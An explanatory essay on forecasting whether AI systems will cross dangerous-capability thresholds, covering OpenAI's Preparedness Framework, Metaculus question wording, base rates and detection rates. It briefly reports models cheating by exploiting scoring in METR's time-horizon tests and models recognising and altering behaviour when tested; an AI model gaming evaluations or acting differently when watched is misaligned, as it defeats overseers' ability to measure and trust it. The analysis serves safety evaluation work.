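# Forecasting whether an AI system will pass a safety evaluation: how judgements become probabilities and how those probabilities are checked

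## What is being forecast, and why put a number on it?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before release, including for the ability to help someone make a weapon. Forecasters estimate the probabilities of the possible results in advance. These events are unusual to forecast because the company that built the system often designs the test, runs it and announces the result.

One such question opened in December 2024 on Metaculus, a website where members of the public post probabilities for future events. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), forecasters judged whether OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, would report a system with a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" by the end of 2025. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; "pre-mitigation" means before the company adds safeguards. In July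 2025 the combined forecast of nine people was 40%. The wording later led to a dispute over the answer, but the core question is whether a developer will report by a given date that one of its models has reached its "High" level for biological risk.

OpenAI defines that level in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks. A model has High biological capability if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what they could have managed with the tools of 2021. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. The level above High is Critical, which applies to a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can run the whole production of a biological threat through connected equipment with no human involved. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release,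 and a Critical model also needs them during development. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework, so these definitions may change.

### What a safety evaluation is, and what "passing" one means

A safety evaluation is a test of an AI system that helps determine whether it is safe to build or release. Many are dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether the system can do something that would help cause serious harm. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators list the ways the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous ones, and try to get the system to do the proxy tasks. If it succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as holding back the release. The developer or evaluator sets the threshold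 in advance, which is the score or finding that triggers the action.

The word "pass" is ambiguous in safety evaluations. A model that passes a test of bioweapons assistance has crossed a threshold, which is bad news for safety, but passing a test of safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, is good news. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports one result of each kind. The company's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and on this and other evidence OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Astra also refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI judged the safeguards as a whole good enough for release. A forecast of "an 80% chance that Astra passes its cyber evaluation" could have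 meant either result. For dangerous capabilities, it is clearer to say that a model crosses the threshold.

### A score, a finding or a trial

"The model reaches High" can still refer to different events, and different people decide them.

The simplest outcome to forecast is whether a score will exceed a level set in advance, because the result then depends only on the score. OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that it chooses beforehand as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. One test of this sort is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions on troubleshooting laboratory protocols. According to *AI and Biological Risk*, a forecaster's 2025 blog post, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on it, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% within their own fields. A forecaster estimating whether the next model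 will exceed 50% mostly needs to know how scores have been changing.

A formal finding is a judgement by a committee. At OpenAI the scores go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of company leaders. The group can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research such as laboratory studies. OpenAI describes the finding as "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a high score does not settle it. The company's leadership can approve or reject the group's recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. A forecast of a finding therefore depends partly on how cautious these people are and how they read ambiguous evidence. It also depends on when they decide. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, but it did not make the designation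 until 1 September. A question about whether there would be a finding by 31 August would have resolved "no", even though the company had strongly indicated its leaning about three weeks earlier.

The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors, describes "uplift studies", which are trials with human participants that measure how much an AI system helps people with a task compared with people who lack access to it. The researchers choose the task, the participants and the analysis, but the result depends on how the participants perform, and in a small trial luck has a large effect on it.

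Anthropic, another developer, ran such a trial on its model Claude Opus 4, with participants who worked on plans for acquiring a bioweapon. *AI and Biological Risk* gives the result as 2.53 times the control group's performance, against a bar of 5 times. The model was thus well short of the bar. Yet Anthropic declared itself unable to rule out that the model had reached ASL-3, its rough counterpart to OpenAI's High. A forecaster could have predicted the trial perfectly and still been wrong about what the company would conclude from it. (The bar itself was odd. The control group scored 25%, and five times that is 125%, so either the scale ran past 100% or no model could have reached the bar.)

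### A probability for something that happens once

The 40% on Metaculus is a degree of belief. It measures how strongly the forecasters expected OpenAI to report a High model by the end of 2025, given what they knew. It can't be a frequency counted over repeated trials, because 2025 happens only once. A bet makes the meaning exact. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if OpenAI makes the report, and another pays $100 if a ball drawn blind from an urn of 40 red and 60 white balls is red. Someone whose probability is 40% should have no preference between the tickets. If she prefers the first, her probability is above 40%.

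Degrees of belief change with information and differ between people. *AI and Biological Risk*, written some time after the July figure, gave 65% for the same question. Neither number is wrong in the way a miscount is, and the outcome alone cannot refute either.

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen. Checking calibration and using formulas to score forecasts both require many questions, because a frequency can't be measured reliably from a few.

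A base rate is how often events of the same kind have happened before. If three of a developer's last fifteen models had crossed some threshold (invented figures), the base rate would be 20%. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4.

### When the number changes the decision

OpenAI's framework commits the company to start work on safeguards once a system "appears likely to cross a capability threshold". A reader might take "likely" to mean 55% or 90%, and a cautious reader might want to act at 20%.

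Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L, which otherwise occurs with probability p. Without the precaution, the expected loss is p × L. The precaution is therefore worth taking when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p exceeds C/L.

In an invented example, a developer can begin building safeguards against biological misuse now for $3 million. If the next model crosses the High threshold and the safeguards are not ready, the release slips and the developer loses $12 million. The break-even probability, C/L, is 3/12, or 25%. At a probability of 40%, the expected loss from waiting is $4.8 million, so the developer should start now. At 15%, it is $1.8 million, so the developer should wait. "Possible but not likely" could describe either probability. If a delay would cost only $4 million, the break-even probability rises to 75%, and the same 40% forecast supports waiting.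 People with different costs can therefore use the same numerical forecast, whereas a verbal one leaves each of them to guess the probability. Disagreement between forecasters affects the decision only if their probabilities fall on opposite sides of the break-even point. When that point is 25%, forecasts of 40% and 55% both support starting now.

The rule rests on assumptions, several of them doubtful in practice:

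- The precaution prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the break-even point doubles, from 25% to 50% in the example.
- The choice is now or never. Often the developer could wait a month for better test results, or pay for a small part of the work first.
- Losses count in proportion to their size. A company that one bad quarter would bankrupt should act at a lower probability than the rule gives.
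- The person who pays C also bears L. A late release costs the developer money, but the victims of a biological attack are other people, and a developer that counts only its own losses will set the bar too high for everyone else.

The threshold is of interest mainly as evidence about harm in the world. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked experts for the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people or cause more than $1 trillion in damage. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put it at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if language models showed certain capabilities. Superforecasters, people chosen for their record in earlier forecasting tournaments, moved less. *AI and Biological Risk* gives their median as 0.38%, rising to 0.7% if models match a top team of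 human experts on the virology test. If the loss is $1 trillion, a precaution that removed the risk entirely would be worth $3 billion a year at the experts' lower figure and $15 billion at the higher one. These are ceilings, since no precaution removes the risk entirely, but a test result that raises the estimated risk fivefold still raises fivefold what it is worth paying to avoid it.

### Can tests of current models support forecasts about later ones?

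The practical reason to forecast is that safeguards take time to build and test. OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with every launch since February 2026, when it first treated a model as High in that field, and it still had to delay parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it built and tested more. A developer that waits for the formal finding before starting this work will be months late. OpenAI seems to accept this. Its 2023 framework made forecasting risks part of its Preparedness team's job, and in June 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, its executives said they expected coming models to reach the High biological level soon and were stepping up safety testing.

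Bengio and colleagues discuss what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can leave a risk neglected. The C/L rule is one way to quantify this dilemma, if someone can estimate the probability p.

Whether anyone can make such forecasts is disputed. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations cannot currently support reliable predictions about the specific capabilities of future systems. Developers look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If they find none, they assume that a somewhat more capable model will be safe. This works only if the precursors appear first, evaluators detect them, and the gap before the dangerous abilities appear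 is long enough to act in. Nobody knows how long that gap is. It could be shorter than the interval between tests, or there could be no gap if the same advance produces both abilities at once.

The measurements are also less reliable than they look. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With better supporting software from other researchers, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A test therefore shows only the minimum a model can do. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart write that forecasters could earn trust through a track record, but that none existed in 2024 and few generations of models may be left before dangerous ones arrive. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues still held that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. They added that a newer problem is that some models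 recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

Much of this criticism is right, but it applies most strongly to using a forecast as proof of safety. A forecast of 40% does not prove that a system is safe, but it is a reason to start building safeguards if the break-even point is 25%. Not knowing how long the gap is makes a probability near zero harder to defend. Declining to give a number does not avoid the problem, because a developer that does nothing is acting as if p were below the break-even point, C/L.

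The objection has more force where the possible loss is enormous. If C/L is 0.1%, the forecaster has to tell 0.05% from 0.5%, and a handful of past models does not provide enough data to do that. The sensible default in such cases is to take the precaution unless there is strong evidence against the danger. Barnett and Thiergart similarly want regulators to halt development when a developer cannot justify the assumptions behind its evaluations.

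These forecasts now have a small track record. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey that the opening question came from, which had 421 respondents between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows AI progress, calls the survey's results on OpenAI's risk levels mixed. Even a much better record would show only how well forecasters predict what evaluators will find. If the evaluators fail to bring out an ability that the model has, a forecaster who predicted "no finding" scores well even though the model is no less dangerous.

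## How should the question be worded so that it can be settled?

People who disagree about an AI system can still check a forecast about it if they agree beforehand on what will count as yes or no. The decision on how a question came out is called its resolution, and the question's author writes the rules for it before anyone forecasts. "Will OpenAI's next model be dangerous in biology?" has no such rules. The Metaculus question about a "pre-mitigation score of High or higher on CBRN" specifies a company, a level and a closing date, but its answer is still open to dispute because OpenAI changed the scale partway through the year.

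### Details the wording has to fix

The AI 2025 Forecasting Survey, from which Metaculus took that question, also asked about scores on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Even there the organisers faced choices that could change the answer. A question about a test result should fix at least the following:

- Which system counts. "An OpenAI model" might include models that the company uses only internally, or versions that someone has fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular purpose. Developers don't necessarily test all of these. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a complaint from Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models.
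- Which version of the test. For Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, the organisers fixed the question to the tasks as they stood in August 2024. They set no such protection for OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks. Its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of them rely on live web pages, so Epoch AI warns that scores from different months are hard to compare.
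- How many attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the organisers accepted only single-attempt scores. They therefore excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had announced for its o3 model, which they understood to be the best of five attempts. (Epoch AI's later write-up nevertheless lists 71.7% as the starting score after o3.)
- What budget. RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning research problems. The leading score at the end of 2024 came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 128 half-hour attempts at each problem and keeping the best, at a cost of about $1,300. The organisers accepted it because hiring human experts would have cost more.
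- With or without safeguards. A model may be able to give dangerous help before its developer adds safeguards and refuse nearly every such request afterwards.
- Who reports the result. Survey respondents saw a starting score of about 24% for o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That figure rested on OpenAI's own testing. The final score came from Epoch AI, whose best figure for o3 was 18.7%, so the start and the finish were on different scales.
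- By what date, for both the result and the evidence of it. The US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 on Cybench while the survey was open, but the organisers did not know this and told respondents that the record was 35%. Epoch AI also changed its OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its write-up.
- What happens if someone changes or drops the test.

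People tend to neglect the last item because they write the question while the test still exists. The RE-Bench question specified "the original 7" tasks, but the score that resolved it covered five. The Cybench score covered 39 of the 40 tasks because Anthropic had not managed to run the remaining one. The model solved 32 of the 39, or 82%, and the missing task could have moved the score only to 80% or 82.5%. The gap therefore hardly mattered, but if the threshold had been 81%, the missing task could have changed the answer.

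### Four questions about OpenAI's risk levels

The survey's risk-level questions had a worse problem than a missing task. When the survey opened on 30 November 2024, OpenAI was grading its models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories: CBRN, cybersecurity, persuasion and model autonomy. Model autonomy covered abilities such as acquiring resources and carrying out chains of actions without help. For each category, respondents estimated the probability that OpenAI would report a grade higher than that of o1-preview, its newest reasoning model, by the end of 2025.

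The survey's own pages give different starting grades for o1-preview. Dean and Lifland list it as Low on CBRN and Medium on cybersecurity, while Epoch AI lists the reverse. Epoch AI is right, since OpenAI's system card, the safety report published with the model, lists Medium for CBRN and persuasion and Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The survey's questions also make sense only with these grades, because "Medium or higher on Cybersecurity" would not be an increase for a model already at Medium. Anyone who relied on the wrong grades would have thought CBRN had to rise two levels in a year, when it had to rise only one.

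Two of the questions were easy to settle. OpenAI graded o3-mini Medium on autonomy, and it graded Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, Medium on cybersecurity. Both grades came before 15 April 2025, when OpenAI replaced its framework. The new version has no Medium level and no category called model autonomy, so if the grades had come a few months later, these questions could have had the same problem as the other two.

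The new framework tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI removed persuasion, saying it would handle that risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It also dropped radiological and nuclear threats from the name of the CBRN category. In May 2025 Dean and Lifland announced that the CBRN and persuasion questions would therefore resolve as ambiguous. At that point OpenAI had not reported a model that reached High. It had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with biological threats, and then found that o3 and o4-mini did not reach High in any category.

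The write-up that Epoch AI published in January 2026 with the survey's organisers counts the CBRN question as a Yes and drops persuasion.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting level | Dean and Lifland, May 2025 | Epoch AI, January 2026 | Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, Medium or higher | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model autonomy, Medium or higher | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CBRN, High or higher | Medium | To resolve as ambiguous | Yes | Open in November 2025 |
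| Persuasion, High or higher | Medium | To resolve as ambiguous | Not applicable | Open in July 2026 |

Epoch AI briefly explains the Yes by quoting the 2023 definition of High and saying that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". It refers readers to the survey's own page for the detailed reasoning. Its explanation does not discuss the May 2025 ruling.

Under the question's literal wording, "No" or "ambiguous" is easier to defend than "Yes". The question was whether OpenAI would report a pre-mitigation score of High on CBRN. OpenAI had stopped grading CBRN as a category, and "seems to have met this bar" is Epoch AI's assessment of a model, not a report by the company. There is still a decent case for "Yes", because the old and new definitions of High both depend on meaningful help for people with basic training. Someone who forecast 80% in December 2024 because she expected models to become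 that useful would find "ambiguous" unfair.

Changing the ruling was probably more damaging than either ruling would have been on its own. Forecasters can work with a strict or a loose rule if they know which applies, but the organisers announced one treatment in May and applied another after the year's events were known. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* names Eli Lifland as the person in charge of resolving questions and choosing the scoring method. He kept his own name off the leaderboard for that reason, but colleagues of his competed under their names, and one came 10th of 413. There's no sign that this influenced the ruling, but it is a good reason to give the job to someone with no colleagues in the contest.

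Metaculus kept its copies of both disputed questions open after the May 2025 announcement. Its CBRN forecast was 27% around January 2025, based on six people, and in November it was still at its July level of 40%. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which lists the survey questions, shows the persuasion forecast at 52% in November 2025, seven months after OpenAI had removed the category. Most likely few of the forecasters had returned to the question since then. By July 2026 the persuasion forecast had fallen to 15%, but Metaculus still showed no resolution, more than six months after the end of 2025.

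### What to do when the scale disappears

A question's author can prepare for a change of framework in several ways, all of which have drawbacks. The simplest is to state in advance that the question will be void if the framework changes. This protects forecasters from an arbitrary ruling but discards their forecasts. Those forecasts may be the most interesting ones, since developers revise their frameworks partly because models are getting close to the thresholds.

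Another way is to fix the definition in the question itself. The prediction-market question *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level on AI* names version 2 of the framework, gives its date and quotes the threshold for self-improvement. A model is High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", measured against those researchers in 2024. If OpenAI rewrites the category, the original meaning will still be clear, but forecasters won't know who should apply it, because the question depends on OpenAI's own report and OpenAI would by then be using a different definition.

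Someone therefore has to judge whether a model meets a frozen definition. An earlier market question on OpenAI's thresholds used the definitions as they stood on 19 December 2023. Its creator promised to resolve it once he was at least 90% confident that a model, even an unreleased one, had met one of them. The resolution then no longer depends on OpenAI, but forecasters have to predict how confident he will be. A small panel chosen in advance would be less erratic, but somebody would have to persuade its members to do the work, possibly years later.

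It is hard to estimate how often questions fail to resolve clearly. Prieto (2023) found in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that 69 of 111 questions about AI had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, but some of the other 42 were not yet due.

### When the developer cannot rule it out

Even if the framework stays the same, "OpenAI reports a High model" can mean either that OpenAI has shown that a model crossed the High threshold or that it is treating the model as High without proof. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology without such proof. It did the same with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model in its GPT-5 release. OpenAI says in the GPT-5 system card that it has no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm, but is applying the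 High safeguards as a precaution.

This finding is precautionary, meaning that the developer follows the rules for a threshold because it cannot rule out that the model has crossed that threshold. Anthropic made the same kind of finding for Claude Opus 4. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* lists both companies' decisions alongside Google DeepMind's release of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think with extra protections.

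OpenAI's phrasing has varied since. *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news item from December 2025 (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first general-purpose one to have "implemented mitigations for High capability" in cybersecurity. The card for GPT-5.5 Instant says OpenAI is "treating" the model as High in both cybersecurity and biology. None of these statements says outright that a model has crossed the threshold, so a strict resolver could answer No in every case, while a lenient one could answer Yes in most.

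A forecaster therefore has to predict the developer's decision as well as the model's ability. Let c be the probability that the model really has the capability. Let d₁ be the probability that the developer announces High if it does, and d₀ the probability that it announces High if it does not. Then

P(announcement) = c × d₁ + (1 − c) × d₀.

In an invented case, c is 20%. If precautionary findings count, d₁ might be 95% and d₀ 40% for a cautious developer, and the probability of an announcement is 0.19 + 0.32, or 51%. If only confirmed findings count, d₁ might be 50% and d₀ 2%, which gives about 12%. The forecaster's opinion of the model is the same in both cases, but her forecast is about four times higher when the rules count precautionary findings.

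d₀ depends on things that have little to do with biology. Once a company has built safeguards for one High model, treating the next one as High is much easier, which probably helps to explain why these findings have come one after another. A developer may also want to avoid the scrutiny that a High rating brings, which would make it less likely to give one. Epoch AI suggests that survey respondents may have given too much weight to OpenAI's incentive to under-report, though only as a small part of why their CBRN forecasts were low.

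A later question, Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved the* (2025), opened on 1 July 2025 with the same gap. In November, months after the release of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, the forecast date for High in biology and chemistry was still April 2026. That date came from a single forecaster, who may have thought that a precautionary High classification did not count, or may not have returned to the page.

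An invented wording that deals with most of these problems, for the level above High, might run:

> Will OpenAI state publicly, between 1 January and 31 December 2027, that it has found one of its models to be Critical in biological and chemical capability, or that it is treating one as Critical as a precaution? Internal and fine-tuned models count, and the level that matters is the model's capability before safeguards. "Critical" is defined in the Preparedness Framework of 15 April 2025. If OpenAI replaces that definition, the three judges named below will decide by 31 January 2028 whether its statements meet the old one. If OpenAI stops reporting on biology, the question is void.

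A second version of the question without the words about precaution would be useful, because the difference between the two forecasts would show how much of the probability comes from expected caution. The fallback clause matters because OpenAI is revising the framework again.

### One test, three results

Numerical questions avoid the trouble with official findings only if the evaluator produces one number. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR reported the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol as 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating, which means getting the score by exploiting the scoring or the set-up instead of doing the task.

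Counting those runs as failures gives the lowest figure, and counting them as successes gives the highest, which is at least 24 times as large. Suppose a question had offered the answers "under a day", "between a day and a week" and "over a week". METR's result would have supported all three, even though nobody disputed what the model had done in any run.

How to count runs in which the model cheated depends on what the forecast is for. An employer who wants to know how much work the model can do should count them as failures, because the work was not done. Someone worried about dangerous abilities has more reason to be careful, because a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. However, the run doesn't show that it could, so counting it as a success requires an assumption. For most questions, the sensible default is therefore the low figure, which counts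 cheating as failure, with the other figures reported alongside it. The question's author also needs to check that the test can measure the range the question covers. METR had said in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, so a question about a 100-hour horizon could not be reliably resolved on that test.

### A share of votes is not a probability

When no test can settle an outcome, such as the general speed of AI progress, the question can ask how a panel will judge it. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a panel of experts who make monthly forecasts about AI, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for progress up to 2030. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match to what had happened. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose "rapid" and 28% to choose "slow".

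In November 2025 the institute reported these figures as probabilities, saying that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of rapid progress. A reader objected that the panellists had not given probabilities. If one expert is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and another is 99% sure of it, both answer 30%. Similarly, a prediction that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean that she has a 55% chance of winning.

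One of the report's authors defended the method on the grounds that letting a panel decide later makes it possible to reward accurate answers to a question that no measurement could resolve, and that groups tend to judge better than individuals. These are fair reasons to ask the question this way, but they don't turn the answer into a probability. The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose an outcome equals her probability of that outcome only if the panel would be unanimous. Suppose she gives rapid progress a 10% probability, expects 80% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and expects 15% to choose "rapid" even if it does not (invented figures). The share she should expect is 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 15%, or 21.5%, which is more than double the probability she gives to rapid progress.

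Respondents also needed to know which summary of their uncertainty to give. Someone who sees a 51% chance of a transformation so obvious that every panellist would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance that none would, could reasonably forecast the share choosing "rapid" as 51%, the mean, or 100%, the median. The mean is the best answer if the organisers score by squared error, and the median is best if they score by absolute error.

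The institute accepted the correction, and by early December 2025 it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It also agreed that the results should include the words "best matching", because panellists had to choose one of the three scenarios even if they expected less progress than the slow one described. The slow scenario was already ambitious: in it, AI handles about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.

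## Where does the first number come from?

Developers often describe what they expect in words, so a forecaster may have to begin by turning a sentence into a number. In its *Deep research system card*, OpenAI wrote that it expected models to "cross this threshold in the near future", referring to the High threshold in biology, but it gave no probability or date.

### What "the near future" could have meant

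OpenAI published the Deep Research card on 25 February 2025. In April it found that its next models, o3 and o4-mini, did not reach High. On 18 June it wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected "upcoming" models to reach High, again without giving a date. On 17 July, 142 days after publishing the card, it treated ChatGPT agent as High.

OpenAI's expectation came true in under five months if a precautionary finding counts, but it is still unresolved if the crossing must be confirmed, because OpenAI has kept to the cautious wording. In 2026 it was still "treating" GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High, as it had done with GPT-5.5.

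Readers in February 2025 could have drawn different forecasts from the sentence. In an invented example, one reader takes it to mean an 85% chance within six months, and another takes it to mean a 60% chance within two years. If the second reader thinks the chance is the same in every month, her forecast for the first six months is about 20%. A developer that should start building safeguards when the chance within six months reaches 25% would start on the first reading and wait on the second. Both readers could claim afterwards that what happened in July proved them right.

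Gaps this large are common. In *Words of estimative probability*, Collins retells how Sherman Kent, a US intelligence analyst, took "serious possibility" in a report about an attack to mean roughly 65%. When he asked his colleagues what they took it to mean, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

There is now much better evidence than one office's answers. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave percentages for 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, tabulated the answers of 5,174 of them, including the range left after removing the lowest and highest tenth of answers:

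| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75–95% |

"Realistic possibility" had the widest spread of answers among the 19 phrases. British intelligence reports officially use it to mean 40–50%, but the median reader takes it to mean a higher probability. The people who took the quiz were mostly well-educated native English speakers from Britain and America, and a more mixed group might disagree even more.

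People trained in statistics don't seem to agree much more than others about what probability phrases mean. Willems, Albers and Smeets (2019), in *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases*, asked 881 people about 29 phrases and found wide disagreement among statisticians as well as everyone else.

Official scales help only if readers see them. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers meant. They measured how much each answer overlapped with the official range. If the official range is 5–20% and a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 percentage points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average overlap was 32% when people saw only the words and 66% when the official numbers followed in brackets. A link to a table of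 definitions made little difference. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants opened such a link only one time in eight.

The scales also differ from each other. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that "likely" means 66–100% on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale, 66–90% on the European Food Safety Authority's and 60–90% on NATO's.

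Kucharski did not ask about "we expect". If people read it about the same way as "likely", most would put OpenAI's statement between 60% and 85%. A forecaster could reasonably go higher, because OpenAI knows more about its unreleased models than outsiders do and also makes the finding itself. The missing date is a harder problem, because no official scale for probability words defines "the near future" in months. The forecaster has to choose a date and then estimate the probability for that date.

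### Counting past cases

A base rate gives a starting number that doesn't depend on anyone's phrasing, but the forecaster has to choose which past events to count. With AI evaluations there are usually very few comparable events, so the plain fraction can be absurd. If none of four models crossed a threshold, the fraction is 0%, but four cases can't show that a crossing is impossible.

Laplace's rule, named after the French mathematician, is a standard repair. Suppose every case has the same unknown chance of a yes, and that before seeing any cases the forecaster considers every value from 0 to 100% equally plausible. After s yeses in n cases, her probability for the next case is

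P = (s + 1) / (n + 2).

This amounts to adding one imaginary yes and one imaginary no to the record. Zero out of four becomes 1/6, or 17%. For the invented developer with three crossings in fifteen models, the estimate rises from 20% to 4/17, or 24%. The correction shrinks as the number of cases grows.

The choice of reference class usually matters more than the formula. For example, OpenAI treated o1-preview, o3-mini, Deep Research, and o3 with o4-mini as below High in biology, then treated ChatGPT agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High. These eight launches are not a complete list.

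| Launches counted | Treated as High | Laplace's rule for the next one |
|---|---|---|
| The first four | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| All eight | 4 of 8 | 50% |
| The last four | 4 of 4 | 83% |

A forecaster in June 2025 had only the first row, from which Laplace's rule gives 17%. Counting more of OpenAI's older models would have lowered her estimate further, but the next launch on the list was rated High. Laplace's rule ignores the order of the cases, and models were getting better at biology with each launch. A class drawn from several companies' newest models would have given her a somewhat better estimate. It would have included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had just made its own precautionary finding, and one yes in five cases gives 2/7, or 29%.

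The last row is the sensible one to use for the next OpenAI model, and its 83% is probably too low. The company has already built the safeguards, and a more capable successor is unlikely to drop back below the threshold. Pooling all eight launches would use more data, but half of that data comes from before the change.

When there are few real cases, the estimate depends heavily on how many imaginary ones are added to them. Adding one yes and one no turns zero out of four into 17%, while adding half of each, as some statisticians do, gives 10%. With no real cases, both methods give 50%, which is an unreasonable starting point for something like a first successful attack.

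The other is the unit of time. Suppose a certain kind of finding has not occurred in two years of testing (an invented figure). If we count in years, Laplace's rule gives a 1/4, or 25%, chance of a finding in the coming year. If we count in months, there have been 24 without a finding. The rule then gives a probability of 25/26 that the next month has none, 26/27 for the month after that, and so on up to 36/37 for the twelfth. Multiplying these gives a 25/37 chance of no findings in the year, or a 32% chance of at least one. A forecaster with no reason to prefer either unit should treat the difference between 25% and 32% as noise.

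### Splitting the question

Many questions about evaluations need two things to happen. Somebody has to test a new model and publish the result before the closing date, and the model has to cross the threshold. The probability of both is

P(yes) = P(result published in time) × P(threshold crossed, given a published result).

The split is useful because each part has its own evidence. Release schedules and past delays help estimate the first probability, and test scores help estimate the second. If a developer has an 80% chance of publishing in time and a published model has a 30% chance of crossing, the forecast is 24%.

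The words "given a published result" are easy to forget. A developer may take longer to publish a result for a model that crosses the threshold, because it has to build safeguards before release. In an invented example, the next model has a 40% chance of crossing. The chance that its result is published in time is 90% if it stays below the threshold and 65% if it crosses. The chance of a published crossing is therefore 0.40 × 0.65, or 26%. The overall chance of a published result is 80%, and a forecaster who multiplies that by 40% gets 32%, which is too high. She needed to multiply by 32.5%, the chance of a crossing given a result published in time.

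When the question is what an AI system can really do, a third factor is whether the tests detect the ability. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place all dangers on a single scale of severity. An AI system has a true level on that scale, and evaluators have tests at various points along it. The evaluators' estimate is the highest level at which a test finds the system capable. They assume that tests can miss an ability but never overstate it, so this estimate is a lower bound on the true level.

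The chance of noticing that a system has crossed a threshold then depends on how much testing covers the stretch between the threshold and the system's true level. If the tests are equally sensitive along that stretch, the chance is

P(detected) = 1 − e^(−k × d),

where d is how far the system is past the threshold and k is the sensitivity of the tests. Measure d in generations of models and set k at 1 (invented values). A system half a generation past the threshold has a 39% chance of detection. At one generation the chance is 63%, and at two it is 86%. Detection is therefore least likely just after a crossing, when a warning would be most useful.

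Bova and colleagues concede that measuring the sensitivity of real tests is hard, so the formula is better for understanding the delay than for calculating a forecast. The formula also leaves out precautionary findings.

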